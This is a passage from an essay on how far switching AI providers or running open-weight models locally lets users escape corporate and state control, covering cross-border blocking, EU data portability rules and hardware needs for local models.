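Changing AI provider is far easier than emigrating, since a user can cancel one subscription and start another within minutes. But both companies have to obey the same government, and if their models make similar mistakes, the user may get the same wrong answer from each. Switching puts pressure on a company's prices and policies but hardly any on the state.

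Using a foreign provider resembles emigration, in that the user's own country can block the move and the other side can refuse to let the user in. China blocks the main American chatbots, and American companies also turn Chinese users away. In 2024 OpenAI began blocking Chinese software developers from using its models. In 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based.

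Data portability makes it easier to switch providers. European Union law lets people obtain the personal data they have given a company in a form that another company can read. This right generally doesn't cover what the company has inferred about them, so an assistant that has learned a user's habits over several years is hard to replace. For businesses and public bodies, the EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers switch and, from January 2027, to stop charging them for it. These rules help only if there is a better provider to move to.

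Open-weight models let citizens and client states alike leave a provider more completely. A downloaded copy runs without an internet connection, so its developer cannot read the conversations. Its errors may also differ from those of the leading models.

Who could benefit from running a model on their own hardware depends on the model's size. At four bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, which fits on an ordinary laptop. One with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes, which requires an expensive server that a university or company could own but most families could not. A government could also restrict this by banning unapproved models, controlling the sale of powerful chips or searching people's computers.

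Even the best local model would not protect its user from the police. Pierre Bayle needed a press to publish his attacks on French policy, but he also needed to be in Rotterdam, where the French authorities could not arrest him. An open-weight model run locally can do some of what the press did for Bayle, but it cannot give its user a passport, a fair trial or a job. It also does not stop a government from using its own AI to watch that user, judge their benefit claims or decide whether they may travel.

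Local models could also reduce pressure to improve the official ones. The people who would notice a political slant in a government's AI system are often those most able to run their own model. If they switch quietly, as the Nigerian railways' most demanding customers did, the official system will lose its best critics while everyone else keeps using it.
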